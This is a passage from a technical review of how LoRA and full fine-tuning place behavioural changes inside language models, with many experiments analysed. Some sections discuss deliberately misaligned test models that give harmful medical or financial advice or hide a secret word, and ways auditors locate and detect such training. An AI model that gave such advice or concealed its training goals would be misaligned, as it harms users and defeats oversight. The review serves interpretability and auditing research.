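Three heads, one in layer 18 and two in layer 21, were in the top five for all three models. If the selections were random and independent, the expected number of heads common to all three would be about 0.001. The overlap is clearly not chance, but heads just below layer 23 that write strongly into the residual stream might rank highly after many kinds of fine-tuning. Ranking the heads of a harmlessly tuned model by the same method would test this.

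The researchers next restored the base model's output for each model's five heads while that model wrote 16 answers to each of nine questions. They compared this with restoring ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Share of misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five selected heads restored | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
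| Random heads restored (average) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

Swapping the selected heads reduced misalignment more than swapping any random set did, and it did not make the answers less coherent. The random control matters most for the medical model, where swapping random heads also lowered the rate somewhat. The selected heads lowered it by 10.6 points more than random heads did, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2. More than half of the medical model's misalignment remained, so other components must also contribute to it.

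Inserting the five heads into the base model gave a similar ordering. At layer 23, the heads moved the residual stream toward the medical direction by 22% of the full difference between the base and tuned models, toward the financial direction by 48% and toward the sports direction by 52%. These percentages compare the averages reported for ten validation questions. They describe an internal measure and do not show that the heads could make the base model give misaligned answers.

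Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the three shared heads do the same job in each model by moving the heads' outputs between the tuned models. They scored each model by the average log-probability per token of a fixed misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. The financial model scored 0.013. Its score fell to −0.107 with outputs from the base model's heads, but only to −0.037 with those from the medical model and 0.004 with those from the sports model. Over all six pairings, the transferred outputs recovered on average between 59% and 119% of the original effect.

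This is good evidence that the heads carry similar signals in all three models, at least for fixed answers. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that it doesn't show which weight updates created those signals. Like the middle-layer heads in the weight-patching study, these heads could be relays for changes that LoRA made in earlier layers. Switching off the adapters in layers 18 and 21 while leaving the rest on would help settle this.

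All three models also shared a learning rate, adapter rank and optimiser seed, as well as a base. If that seed also set the adapters' starting values, the three runs began with the same random A matrices, which initially restrict the inputs an update can use. The shared heads could then reflect this common starting point as well as the structure of Qwen2.5. These heads may also not be the only place the behaviour can arise, since a single adapter at any of several depths can produce emergent misalignment.

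### New directions in the middle layers

The tests on misaligned models suggest that LoRA can act through components the base model already has. Loos and Eberle similarly suggest that LoRA may work like learned steering that activates behaviour the base model can already express. Wang, He and Ling (2026), in *From Behavior to Geometry*, however, found that LoRA created new directions when they tuned models to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. They combined causal localisation with an analysis of the directions that separate one meaning from another. The new directions appeared in the middle layers, at the token positions critical to the task, and were not merely reshaped versions of existing ones.

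Wang, He and Ling use this to explain why the tuned models did well on text like their training data but transferred poorly. A direction that training adds for one domain may be of little use in another. The contrast with misalignment is plausible, because separating word senses is a skill to improve, whereas producing harmful advice may mostly require making some existing responses more likely. But the studies used different measures, and a new direction in the activations does not require a new mechanism, since an existing attention head would produce a new direction if an adapter changed the values it copies.

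They also tested the location by training with a LoRA configuration that concentrated capacity in the middle layers. This improved results within and across domains without a larger training budget. The configuration also encouraged the adapters to use more varied directions and changed how answer tokens were treated, so the gain can't be credited to placement alone.

### How the learning rate changes what a tuned model needs

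A well-controlled swap can establish that part of a model carries a behaviour, or that the behaviour depends on that part, for the prompts tested. It can't show why training produced that arrangement, because the result depends only on the two models' weights and the test inputs. If two training methods reached the same weights, every swap would give the same result for both, even if gradient size determined the behaviour's location in one case and a useful existing feature determined it in the other.

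To learn about causes, researchers have to change the training and repeat the swaps. Loos and Eberle did this by training Qwen2.5 to answer in German at learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, with one pass through the data each time. They swapped the cache for every prompt token except the last.

| Learning rate | German answers from the tuned model with the base cache |
|---|---|
| Up to 10⁻⁵ | about 0% |
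| 10⁻⁴ | 64% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86% |

In the other direction, inserting the tuned cache into the base model made it answer in German 78% to 97% of the time at every learning rate. So at low rates, the changed prompt processing was both sufficient and necessary. At high rates it was still sufficient, but the tuned model could usually answer in German without it. The tuned model had acquired a second way to produce German answers, as in the example with a threshold of 2, and this swap alone would not have revealed it.

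The same shift occurred for German in the other two models and for refusals in Qwen2.5, but it was less clear for misalignment. Rank mattered only when the learning rate was high enough. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, German disappeared with the base cache at every rank from 1 to 512. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, German persisted in 10% to 17% of answers for ranks up to 8 and in 65% at rank 512.

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) uses the tuned weights at some token positions and the base weights at others, and finds two routes by which small tuned models produce newly learned facts. Each route alone was less accurate after gentler training, which combined a lower learning rate, no weight decay and some ordinary text in the training data. The learning rate may therefore not be the only cause.

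The German experiment is more direct evidence of an optimisation effect, because changing the learning rate changed the tuned model's dependence on its prompt cache while the base model, task and adapter placement stayed the same. A higher learning rate also makes a model learn more in one pass, so the amount of learning could explain the result. Loos and Eberle found that extra passes had a smaller effect than a higher rate, which makes this explanation less likely, but they did not stop the runs at an equal level of learning. The experiment also concerns token positions rather than layers. Switching off one layer's adapters at a time in the same set of models would show whether the learning rate changes the depth at which the behaviour depends on LoRA.

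## Repeating the training with different random seeds

Many of the results so far come from one training run per setting, so some may be due to chance. Researchers can check by repeating the training with a different seed and keeping everything else the same.

### What a seed changes

In a LoRA run, the seed usually determines the starting values of the matrix A, the order of the training examples and, if the run uses dropout, the units dropped at each step. The base model, training data, optimiser, learning rate, rank and adapter placement stay the same in every repeat.

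One seed normally controls all the random choices in a training run, so when two seeds give different results, it's unclear which choice caused the difference. Giving each choice its own seed would help. For example, a trainer could keep the same initial values for LoRA's A matrix and change only the order of the examples.

Researchers can compare runs with different seeds by their weights, their activations, the layers where the change appears, or their behaviour. Runs can agree on one of these and differ on another. Suppose a matrix takes two numbers as input, and a rank-1 adapter multiplies a vector b by one of them and adds the result to the output. With one seed the adapter uses the first number, and with another it uses the second. The two weight updates have a cosine similarity of zero. Yet when the two numbers are equal, both adapters add the same vector, so the models behave identically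 if this is true throughout the test text. On the input (1, −1), one adapter adds b and the other subtracts it, so a test on unfamiliar text could reveal a difference.

### How much a few runs can establish

Suppose early and late adapters work equally well, so that chance alone decides which does better in each run. The probability that n runs all favour the same side is:

2 × (1/2)ⁿ

If there were no real difference between two settings, and each run were equally likely to favour either one, all the runs would agree by chance 25% of the time with three runs, about 6% with five and about 3% with six. Three runs that agree on a direction are therefore weak evidence by themselves. In the speech study, for example, upper adapters beat middle ones with all three seeds, but the confidence interval for the difference still included zero.

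When runs with different seeds show the largest change in the same layer, the strength of that evidence depends on which layers were plausible before the experiment. If the largest change were equally likely to fall in any of 24 layers, three runs would all peak in the same layer with a probability of (1/24)², or about 0.2%. But change rises toward the output in almost all ordinary fine-tuning. If the peak fell at random among only the last three layers, three runs would agree 11% of the time.

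### Fifteen adapters that predict brain activity

Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, compared 15 seeds at several levels of the same model. They used LoRA to adapt Qwen3-Omni, which processes text, audio and video, to predict the brain scans of four people watching the television series *Friends*. They put rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices up to layer 32 of 48. A linear readout, trained alongside the adapters, turned the activations at layer 32 into predictions for 1,000 brain regions.

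For each of the 105 pairs of seeds, the researchers compared how the two runs had changed the original model. The figures below are cosine similarities, except the last, which is a correlation.

| What changed | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|
| Weights | 0.026 |
| Output of a single adapted module | 0.151 |
| Activations after 1 layer | 0.355 |
| Activations after 16 layers | 0.595 |
| Activations at layer 32 | 0.860 |
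| Predictions, using one shared readout | 0.934 |

The updates from the 15 runs were nearly perpendicular, which is expected because each seed draws a different matrix A. Comparing the weights alone therefore can't show that the runs learned unrelated things. The updates were also large enough to matter. The most they could stretch an input was 0.6 to 0.8 times the most the frozen matrices could.

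The models also performed almost equally well. Their correlation with the measured brain responses averaged 0.3261, compared with 0.2907 for a readout on the frozen model, and had a standard deviation of 0.00024 across seeds. The seed-specific part of each prediction was about a tenth the size of the whole and had almost no correlation (−0.003) with the brain responses.

Agreement could rise with depth simply because random differences average out. Suppose every layer adds the same shared change plus independent noise. After n layers, the shared part is n times as large, but the noise is only √n times as large. If the agreement after one layer is ρ, the agreement after n layers is:

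nρ / (nρ + 1 − ρ)

This gives 0.81 after eight layers, starting from 0.355. Ying and colleagues got 0.82 to 0.87 by fitting a model of independent noise, but the measured agreement at that depth was only 0.43 to 0.54, so the differences between seeds did not cancel as independent noise would. Later layers may have carried them forward or added to them.

The agreement peaked at layer 32 and fell to between 0.74 and 0.82 by the last layer. The readout takes its input from layer 32, so training directly rewards useful activations there. Layer 32 is also the last layer with adapters. Either choice could explain the peak. Stopping the adapters at layer 24 while leaving the readout at layer 32 would help separate the two explanations.

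These similarities measure how closely the direction of the change matches between runs at each depth, not how much of the change each layer produced. Two runs could agree closely at layer 32 even if one produced most of the change in layers 5 to 10 and the other in layers 20 to 30. The study is therefore good evidence that LoRA runs can learn the same function, but it does not show that they learn it in the same layers.

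The researchers also combined adapters from one seed with the readout from another. This lowered the score by 0.0012 with the original readouts and by 0.0024 with readouts recalculated after training. They describe both drops as within the spread between seeds, but both exceed 0.00077, which they use elsewhere as the smallest distinguishable difference. Still, the drops are only about 3% and 7% of LoRA's gain, so the adapters were nearly interchangeable.

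This stability depended on the training settings. At rank 32, with a higher learning rate for the readout, the standard deviation was 0.00109 over nine runs. One of five runs diverged at rank 64, and both runs diverged at rank 128. The LoRA scale rose with rank, and the researchers had tuned the learning rate for rank 16, so the higher-rank runs may have taken steps that were too large.

The study also shows that estimating variation from only a few runs can give too low a value. Four runs with the rank-16 recipe had a standard deviation of 0.00007, less than a third of the standard deviation across 15 seeds.

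### The medical model with three seeds

Ciaperoni and colleagues checked the effect of the random seed by fine-tuning the 0.5-billion-parameter medical model in three separate runs. The layer profiles from these runs correlated at 0.99, with the largest change in layer 22. The researchers call their experiments illustrative, and they posted code for reproducing the study.

Even with a correlation of 0.99, the peak could have been in different layers in different runs. Suppose two 24-layer profiles are zero for the first 21 layers, and one ends with the values 10, 9 and 8 while the other ends with 9, 10 and 8. The first peaks at layer 22 and the second at layer 23, but their correlation is 0.995 because both are flat at first and high at the end.

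The causal test is more informative. The three harmful models recommended urgent care for 8.6% to 10.8% of the urgent prompts. Restoring the base model's hidden state at layer 22 raised the rate to between 22.6% and 23.7%, a difference of one prompt out of 93. The harmful behaviour and its partial reversal at layer 22 were both stable across seeds. The test compared layer 22 only with layer 3, so it does not show that layer 22 was better than layers 21 or 23.

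Repeating the training with new seeds can't correct a problem with the measure. If a few very large dimensions dominate the score in every run, each run will show the same misleading peak. In the larger Qwen3-4B model, standardising the dimensions moved the peak from the last layer to layer 15 of 36. The researchers report the three-seed check only for the smallest model.

### Rank-1 adapters with five seeds

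Training can be much less stable when an adapter has only one direction. In *When Is Rank-1 Enough?*, Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026) used rank-1 LoRA to train BLIP-2, a model that takes images and text, to write captions. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures similarity to human-written captions. Over five seeds, standard LoRA averaged 135.37, with a standard deviation of 7.10.

Another method tested, Gap-Init, replaces the random starting direction with one estimated from the model. For each layer, it takes the average difference between text and image activations, then sets B to that direction and A to zero. Gap-Init averaged 140.57 with a standard deviation of 1.44.

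The difference in stability is large, but the paper's headline comparison exaggerates the difference in performance. It gives 98.08 for standard LoRA and 140.59 for Gap-Init, a gap of more than 42 points, while the averages over five seeds differ by only 5.2 points. The run that scored 98.08 can't have been one of the five standard LoRA runs, because their mean and standard deviation rule out any score below about 121. This minimum also makes it hard to accept the paper's description of some of the five runs as catastrophic collapses.

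The explanation for the instability is uncertain too. Zhao, Han and Hovy argue that a random output direction is nearly perpendicular to the useful one, so the useful gradient is tiny. But by their own description, only A is random in standard LoRA, so the seed restricts the input, while the gradient determines the output direction. Starting with a random B and a zero A would test whether Gap-Init works because it starts B in a good direction or because it starts with B nonzero and A at zero.

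The instability may also be specific to this model or setup. In Qwen2-VL-7B, another model that takes images, random initialisation scored 143.67 and Gap-Init 144.11.

All the captioning adapters in the five-seed comparison were in the top six layers, so the experiment cannot show whether the location of the change varied. It does indicate how easily chance could affect a comparison of locations. With a standard deviation of 7.10, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 10 points, even if their placements are equally good. When the researchers chose layers by the size of the gap between text and image activations, standard LoRA scored 102.15 instead of 98.08. If the variation in those runs was similar, a four-point difference would be twice its standard error only with about 25 runs of each placement.

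### Testing the robustness of emergent misalignment

A behaviour can also fail to replicate because the training data differs. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested the robustness of emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by varying the order of training, the adapter configuration and the length of the answers. They report no repeats with different seeds.

Their data contained 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They trained some models on risky, then safe, then risky answers, and others on safe, then risky, then safe answers. They used either a single rank-1 adapter or rank-32 adapters on all the target modules. During training, they repeatedly sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and used another language model to judge them.

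Training on risky answers produced broad misalignment in both adapter configurations, which supports the original finding. In the first experiments, about 40 safe examples were enough to sharply reduce the misalignment. The models then resisted a second round of risky training, so the safe training seemed to have given them lasting protection.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again after safe training. The apparent protection therefore depended largely on answer length. Longer answers might also have given the model more text per example, and so more training in the safe phase.

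The researchers also tested a possible internal sign of misalignment. Earlier work by Turner and colleagues had linked its onset to a sudden turn in the direction of a rank-1 adapter. To detect such turns, Rao and colleagues took the adapter's vector v at step t and calculated:

cosine of [v(t−5) − v(t)] and [v(t+5) − v(t)]

A value of −1 means the vector is moving in a straight line, and +1 means it has reversed direction. The paper reports a spike near step 200 in the first phase of training, but no similar spike in the later phases, even when the behaviour changed. It also reports that the first spike did not match the rise in misalignment. This finding is weaker because it appears to rest on comparing a spike in the rank-1 run with misalignment rates from the rank-32 run.

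These experiments show a weakness in relying only on repeated runs with different seeds, though they do not test which layers produce misalignment. If the researchers had repeated their original training with 20 seeds, every run would have used the same long safe answers, and the apparent protection might have replicated every time.

### What a stable location rules out

The strongest argument for repeating runs is that several layers can often produce the same behaviour, as layers 21 and 41 did in the insecure-code experiments. If the random initialisation of A determined which layer produced the behaviour when all layers were trained together, the location would change between seeds. A location that stays the same over enough runs rules this out. It is also more useful to an auditor who expects another model to have been trained with the same recipe.

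But the cause could still be the optimiser. In the earlier two-layer example, plain gradient descent and Adam divided the effect differently between the layers. Neither involved any randomness, so changing the seed would have made no difference. Adapter placement can also produce a result that stays the same across seeds. If the trainer puts adapters only in the last six layers, the first weight change will be in those layers whatever the seed.

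Repeating the training with different seeds also cannot show how much a location depends on earlier training. In one Qwen model, the parameters Sehanobish and Lovering selected were at a stable depth across seeds, but their depth was different in the instruction-tuned version.

A location that varies across seeds doesn't rule out learned structure either. If a model has two equally suitable layers, the optimiser might use one with some seeds and the other with the rest, so the location would vary only between layers that the base model had made suitable. Steering vectors trained at one layer can also have low similarity across seeds even if that layer is suitable.

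### Varying seed, optimiser and placement together

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to repeat the same seeds under several optimisers and adapter placements. Zhao, Han and Hovy's captioning experiments are a partial precedent. They compared two ways of choosing layers, using both random initialisation and Gap-Init. The choice of layers made a four-point difference with random initialisation and only a 0.5-point difference with Gap-Init. The four-point difference is hard to interpret because random initialisation was unstable, and the experiments measured caption quality, not where in the model the change occurred.

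A fuller experiment could train a 24-layer model on the medical data, using AdamW and plain gradient descent. Each optimiser would be tested in separate runs with adapters in all layers, in layers 1 to 16, and in layers 9 to 24. The ranges overlap so that every run includes a suitable middle layer. The table shows where the behaviour change would appear under each of two simple explanations.

| Layers with adapters | Layer 12 is the most suitable | Training favours the highest adapted layer |
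|---|---|---|
| 1 to 24 | 12 | 24 |
| 1 to 16 | 12 | 16 |
| 9 to 24 | 12 | 24 |

If the location of the behaviour change instead depends on how the optimiser responds to gradient size, it should differ between AdamW and plain gradient descent even when the adapters are in the same layers.

Each of the six combinations would need at least six runs, or at least 36 in total. Training three starting versions of A with two data orders each would provide the six runs and separate the two sources of randomness. Changing which other layers have adapters could also change layer 12's random starting values, so the researchers should generate A separately for each layer to keep those values the same.

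The researchers would tune the learning rate for each combination and stop every run at the same rate of bad advice. To find the layers that matter, they would measure the probability of a bad answer with one layer's adapters switched off at a time, and separately with only one layer's adapters switched on at a time.

Repeated runs would let researchers compare a shift between combinations with the variation between seeds. Suppose the location of the behaviour change has a standard deviation of one layer across seeds within each combination. A two-layer difference between two combinations would then be about 1.4 times its standard error with one run each, and about 3.5 times with six runs each.

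A second set of 36 runs on correct medical advice would test whether the location is specific to the behaviour. If the adapters in layer 12 mattered most after both kinds of training, layer 12 might be suitable for changing medical answers in general. If they mattered only after training on bad advice, regardless of optimiser or placement, there would be much stronger evidence for a learned structure specific to that behaviour.

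## Low-rank adaptation compared with full fine-tuning

Most of the experiments on misaligned models described earlier used LoRA, but a developer could produce the same behaviour with full fine-tuning. An auditor who has learned what to look for and where from LoRA-tuned test models needs to know whether those lessons also apply to fully fine-tuned models.

### Intruder dimensions

Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple terms:

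W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the input's component along a direction v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and outputs the result along a direction u. The terms are ordered from the largest σ to the smallest. The u directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v directions.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA often creates strong output directions that resemble none of the base model's. They call these intruder dimensions, and find them in four steps:

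1. Decompose the base matrix and the tuned matrix.
2. Take the k tuned output directions with the largest singular values (10 in the main results).
3. For each one, find its highest cosine similarity with any of the base matrix's output directions.
4. If even the highest similarity is below a threshold ε, count the direction as an intruder.

Suppose a 100-by-100 base matrix stretches each coordinate axis by a different amount between 1 and 2, so its singular vectors are the axes. A rank-1 update adds 10vvᵀ, where every entry of v is 0.1. The strongest direction in the new matrix is close to v and has a singular value of about 11.5. Its cosine with every axis is only about 0.1, so it is an intruder at a threshold of 0.5. If training had instead raised the stretch along one axis from 2 to 12, the update would have had the same rank and size, but the strongest direction would have been that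 axis, so there would be no intruder.

Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks and examined LLaMA models that other researchers had tuned on mathematics, code or general instructions. LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa and up to at least 256 in LLaMA2-7B. Full fine-tuning produced almost none among the ten strongest directions. At rank 2048, the LLaMA2-7B model tuned on mathematics had none and closely resembled the fully fine-tuned one.

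Four LoRA variants (AdaLoRA, LoRA+, PiSSA and VeRA) also produced intruders, and repeating one RoBERTa task with five seeds barely changed their number. The contrast with full fine-tuning was weaker outside the strongest directions. In the models tuned on code, LoRA and full fine-tuning produced similar numbers of intruders when counted throughout the matrices.

Rank may not be the only reason that intruders disappeared in RoBERTa. The rank-1 runs had a learning rate 64 times that of the rank-64 runs, because α was twice the rank and the product of α and the learning rate was held constant. In a separate test at rank 8, higher learning rates produced more intruders. Freezing A and training only B sharply reduced the number. The number of intruders therefore depends heavily on how the adapter is trained, even when the task and base model stay the same.

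The counts are totals for whole models, so they do not show whether intruders are more common at some depths. Counting them separately in each layer would show whether they contribute to the late peak in activation change.

### Forgetting and the strongest new directions

Shuttleworth and colleagues also tested whether intruders make a model worse at predicting the kind of text used in pre-training, which they call forgetting. They rescaled the strongest intruder in each tuned matrix:

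W_new = W_tuned + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ to 1 leaves the matrix unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. The table shows percentage changes from the tuned model at λ = 0.3.

| Model and task | LoRA rank | Change in task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | −1.6% | −50.6% |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 1 | −8.3% | −14.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
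| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 64 | −5.0% | −12.7% |

Shrinking the intruders reduced forgetting in every case, which is good evidence that they contribute to it. The loss in accuracy was sometimes negligible and sometimes substantial. As a control, the researchers shrank a neighbouring direction from the base model, and forgetting increased. But the model had learned that direction in pre-training, so shrinking it was likely to do damage. Shrinking the rest of the LoRA update by the same amount would better test whether intruders cause more forgetting than other parts of the update.

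The rank-256 mathematics model solved almost as many problems after the researchers reduced its strongest intruder dimensions by 70%, even though an analyst inspecting the weights would probably notice the intruder dimensions first. A conspicuous new direction in a LoRA-tuned model can therefore have little to do with the behaviour under study, and a fully fine-tuned model with the same skill may have no such direction.

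### Traces of the training topic in unrelated text

Other signs of fine-tuning seem to depend more on the data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 test models built from seven chat models. Of these, 20 had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences.

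The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original's activations from the tuned model's and averaged the differences at each of the first five token positions. They interpreted the resulting vectors with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt with a simple repeating pattern and checks which tokens the model predicts next. They also interpreted the vectors by adding them to the tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated requests.

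For a model trained on risky financial advice, the most likely Patchscope tokens included "stocks" and "investments". With the vector added, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced advice on high-growth stocks. Across groups of models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic.

An AI agent that had these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

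Linear CKA ignores constant shifts, so applying it at one of these token positions would hide the difference that Minder and colleagues interpreted. Their main analysis used only the middle layer, so it shows that lower layers had already introduced information about the topic, but not which layer introduced it or where the signal was strongest.

Minder and colleagues suggest that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by favouring words about baking, whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the part of the tuned activation that lay along the average difference with the original model's value. All three models tested then predicted the fine-tuning data less well. The Qwen and Llama models predicted ordinary text better, as expected if the trace is overfitting. Gemma predicted it slightly worse, but replacing other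 directions had a similar effect.

They then mixed ordinary web text into the training data for false facts. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade fell below the level for identifying the general topic. The mixture also made the false facts harder to learn, especially for the Llama model, which may explain some of the weakening.

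Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly tuned test models may be unrealistic substitutes for models trained more broadly. A tool could perform well on narrowly tuned models by detecting a constant bias toward the training topic, then fail on a model that learned a similar behaviour as a small part of varied training.

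The overfitting explanation does not depend on LoRA. Training on a shared topic favours a constant shift under both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and both can produce one. If the explanation is right, switching to full fine-tuning on the same narrow data should weaken the trace less than adding unrelated text does. For intruder dimensions, the switch to full fine-tuning should have the larger effect, at least when compared with LoRA at low ranks.

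### Layers that the adapter settings leave out

Common LoRA settings put adapters on the attention and MLP matrices inside the transformer layers. They leave out the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output matrix, which turns the final vector into token scores. Full fine-tuning normally changes both.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured how weights changed in reinforcement learning on mathematics. In a LoRA run, the embedding and output matrices did not change because they had no adapters. In a full fine-tuning run, their relative changes were about 25% and 43% as large as the average change in the MLPs. The LoRA model had 32 billion parameters and the fully tuned one had 14 billion, and the runs also differed in numerical precision and number of steps, so we can't tell from them how much smaller LoRA's changes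 would be under the same conditions.

These exclusions affect several of the measurements used to locate behaviour:

- In a LoRA model, the difference from the base model is always zero before the first layer. With full fine-tuning, it can begin in the token vectors.
- If LoRA leaves the output matrix and the final normalisation unchanged, any difference in logit lens results comes from the activations. With full fine-tuning, it may also come from the matrix used to read them.
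- Replacing the last layer's activations with the base model's restores the base model's predictions exactly in such a LoRA model. In a fully fine-tuned model, the changed output matrix remains.

Suppose two tuned models raise a harmful word's score by the same amount. Full fine-tuning could do this by changing only that word's row in the output matrix, leaving the activations at every layer unchanged. LoRA with the usual settings has to change the residual stream. The two models could therefore behave identically on the test prompts, even though the LoRA model's activation profile would have a peak and the fully fine-tuned model's would be flat.

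Verma also suggests that changes to the embedding and output matrices caused the fully tuned model to lose some of its general reasoning ability. Its score on the AIME mathematics competition fell from 0.458 to 0.222, while a LoRA model of the same size, which kept those matrices frozen, scored 0.467. This may explain the difference, but full fine-tuning also changed the attention and MLP weights. Putting the base model's embedding and output matrices back into the fully tuned model would test the explanation directly.

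### Procedural dialogue

If LoRA and full fine-tuning produce different behaviour, internal differences between the models may reflect what they learned rather than how each method stores it. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large behavioural gap between the two methods when models were taught to follow customer-service procedures. The models learned from synthetic conversations that followed a flowchart, but never saw the flowchart.

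The base model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for travel booking, and Qwen3-8B for Zoom support and insurance claims. Each trained model handled 200 simulated customers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 graded the conversations. The table gives their grades for task success on a scale from 1 to 5, with Claude's first.

| Procedure | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 2.54 / 3.64 | 2.10 / 3.10 | 4.11 / 4.32 |
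| Zoom support | 3.99 / 4.34 | 4.14 / 4.43 | 4.50 / 4.56 |
| Insurance claims | 1.90 / 3.15 | 2.10 / 3.33 | 4.47 / 4.17 |

Full fine-tuning scored higher with both judges, but the gap was much smaller with GPT-4.1. On travel booking, rank-32 LoRA had a lower held-out loss than full fine-tuning (0.81 compared with 0.89) but followed the procedure less well. Held-out loss measures how well a model predicts each token when the conversation so far is correct. In a live conversation, the model must continue from its own mistakes, and one wrong decision can send the customer down the wrong branch. Two models with similar losses can therefore behave very differently.

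Dennis and colleagues argue that LoRA cannot represent the change these procedures require. They decomposed the full fine-tuning updates and found that the best rank-128 approximation retains only 43% to 51% of the updates' squared size on average. They conclude that a different learning rate or optimiser could not close the gap.

LoRA's low rank limits how closely it can match the update from full fine-tuning, but a different update might produce the same behaviour. In Shuttleworth and colleagues' RoBERTa experiments, full fine-tuning on MultiNLI produced updates with an effective rank above 400, yet rank-1 LoRA reached 86.8% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for full fine-tuning. A high-rank update from full fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the task requires a high-rank update.

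Overfitting is another possible explanation. Dennis and colleagues trained for up to 20 passes through the travel data, and for full fine-tuning they chose the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss. They do not say whether they did the same for LoRA, whose loss began to rise after the third pass. If they tested the adapters from the end of training, the loss of 0.81 comes from a different checkpoint than the one that handled the customers. Overfitting could also explain why the travel scores fell as the rank increased. Testing the checkpoint from the third pass, with several learning rates and seeds, would show how much of the gap remains.

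### Prompt-safety classification

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) controlled these choices more closely in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained an encoder and a decoder, each with about 400 million parameters and the same pre-training data, to classify user prompts as safe or unsafe. Both methods used the same 29,095 training examples. They ran most settings with 15 seeds, and those that required a written reason with nine.

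The models answered in one of three formats. A newly trained classification head chose between the two labels, the decoder wrote a one-word verdict, or it wrote a verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of safe and unsafe prompts classified correctly. "Preset" means a learning rate of 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning.

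| Model and format | Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Full minus LoRA (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, classification head | Preset | 82.6 | 84.6 | 2.06 (1.17 to 2.95) |
| Encoder, classification head | Tuned | 84.4 | 84.1 | −0.37 (−0.75 to 0.00) |
| Decoder, classification head | Preset | 78.0 | 80.8 | 2.75 (1.87 to 3.64) |
| Decoder, verdict | Preset | 78.7 | 81.3 | 2.65 (1.59 to 3.70) |
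| Decoder, verdict and reason | Preset | 82.7 | 82.6 | −0.08 (−1.25 to 1.08) |

For the tuned encoder runs, the researchers tried six learning rates with each method and chose the best on separate validation data. The best rate for both methods was a quarter of the preset one, but LoRA benefited much more from the change. LoRA's advantage in the final test was tiny, and the methods were equivalent within the two-percentage-point margin the researchers had set in advance. With only the preset rates, full fine-tuning would have appeared better.

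In the decoder, LoRA caught up with full fine-tuning when the training examples included a reason after the label. An irrelevant sentence of the same length did not help, so the extra tokens alone do not explain the gain. The model writes the reason after it has chosen the label, so the reason can improve the label only through training. Alderete and colleagues did not tune the decoder's learning rates, so LoRA might have caught up without the reasons if they had.

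Their results also show that freezing the output matrix did not noticeably reduce LoRA's accuracy on this task, although it can affect where changes appear inside the model. When the decoder wrote a verdict, LoRA had to change the answer through the existing output matrix, while full fine-tuning could change the matrix too. With a classification head, both methods trained a new output module. The researchers had expected LoRA to fall further behind when the decoder wrote a verdict, but the gap was almost the same in the two formats.

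Models with equal accuracy on the main test could still behave differently on other tests. Among the decoders trained with reasons, the fully fine-tuned models flagged 34.2% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts as unsafe, compared with 29.1% for the LoRA models. They also caught more of the toxic prompts, 93.0% compared with 88.4%. The fully fine-tuned models may simply have had a lower threshold for calling a prompt unsafe. An interpretability researcher could mistake this for a difference in how the two methods represent harm.

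### What each comparison matches

Using the same numerical learning rate for both methods would not make a comparison fair. As noted earlier, Adam's first step moves each trained weight by about η. In LoRA this applies to the entries of B, so each weight in the full matrix typically changes by:

sη√(r/3k)

This assumes the usual random starting values for A. For a matrix with 4096 columns, a rank of 16 and a scale s of 2, the result is about 0.07η, or one fourteenth of the full fine-tuning step. This smaller step is one reason LoRA often uses a higher learning rate. It may also help explain why LoRA changed the activations less than full fine-tuning in Billa's experiments, which used the same learning rate for both. It is fairer to search equally hard for each method's best learning rate.

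| Comparison | Same training data | Similar behaviour | Learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttleworth and colleagues, RoBERTa | Yes | Task accuracy within four points, but different forgetting | Set separately, no equal search |
| Verma, mathematics | Model size or training setup also differs | No | No equal search |
| Dennis and colleagues, dialogue | Yes | No | One preset rate for each method |
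| Alderete and colleagues, encoder with tuned rates | Yes | Yes, on the main test | Same search for both |
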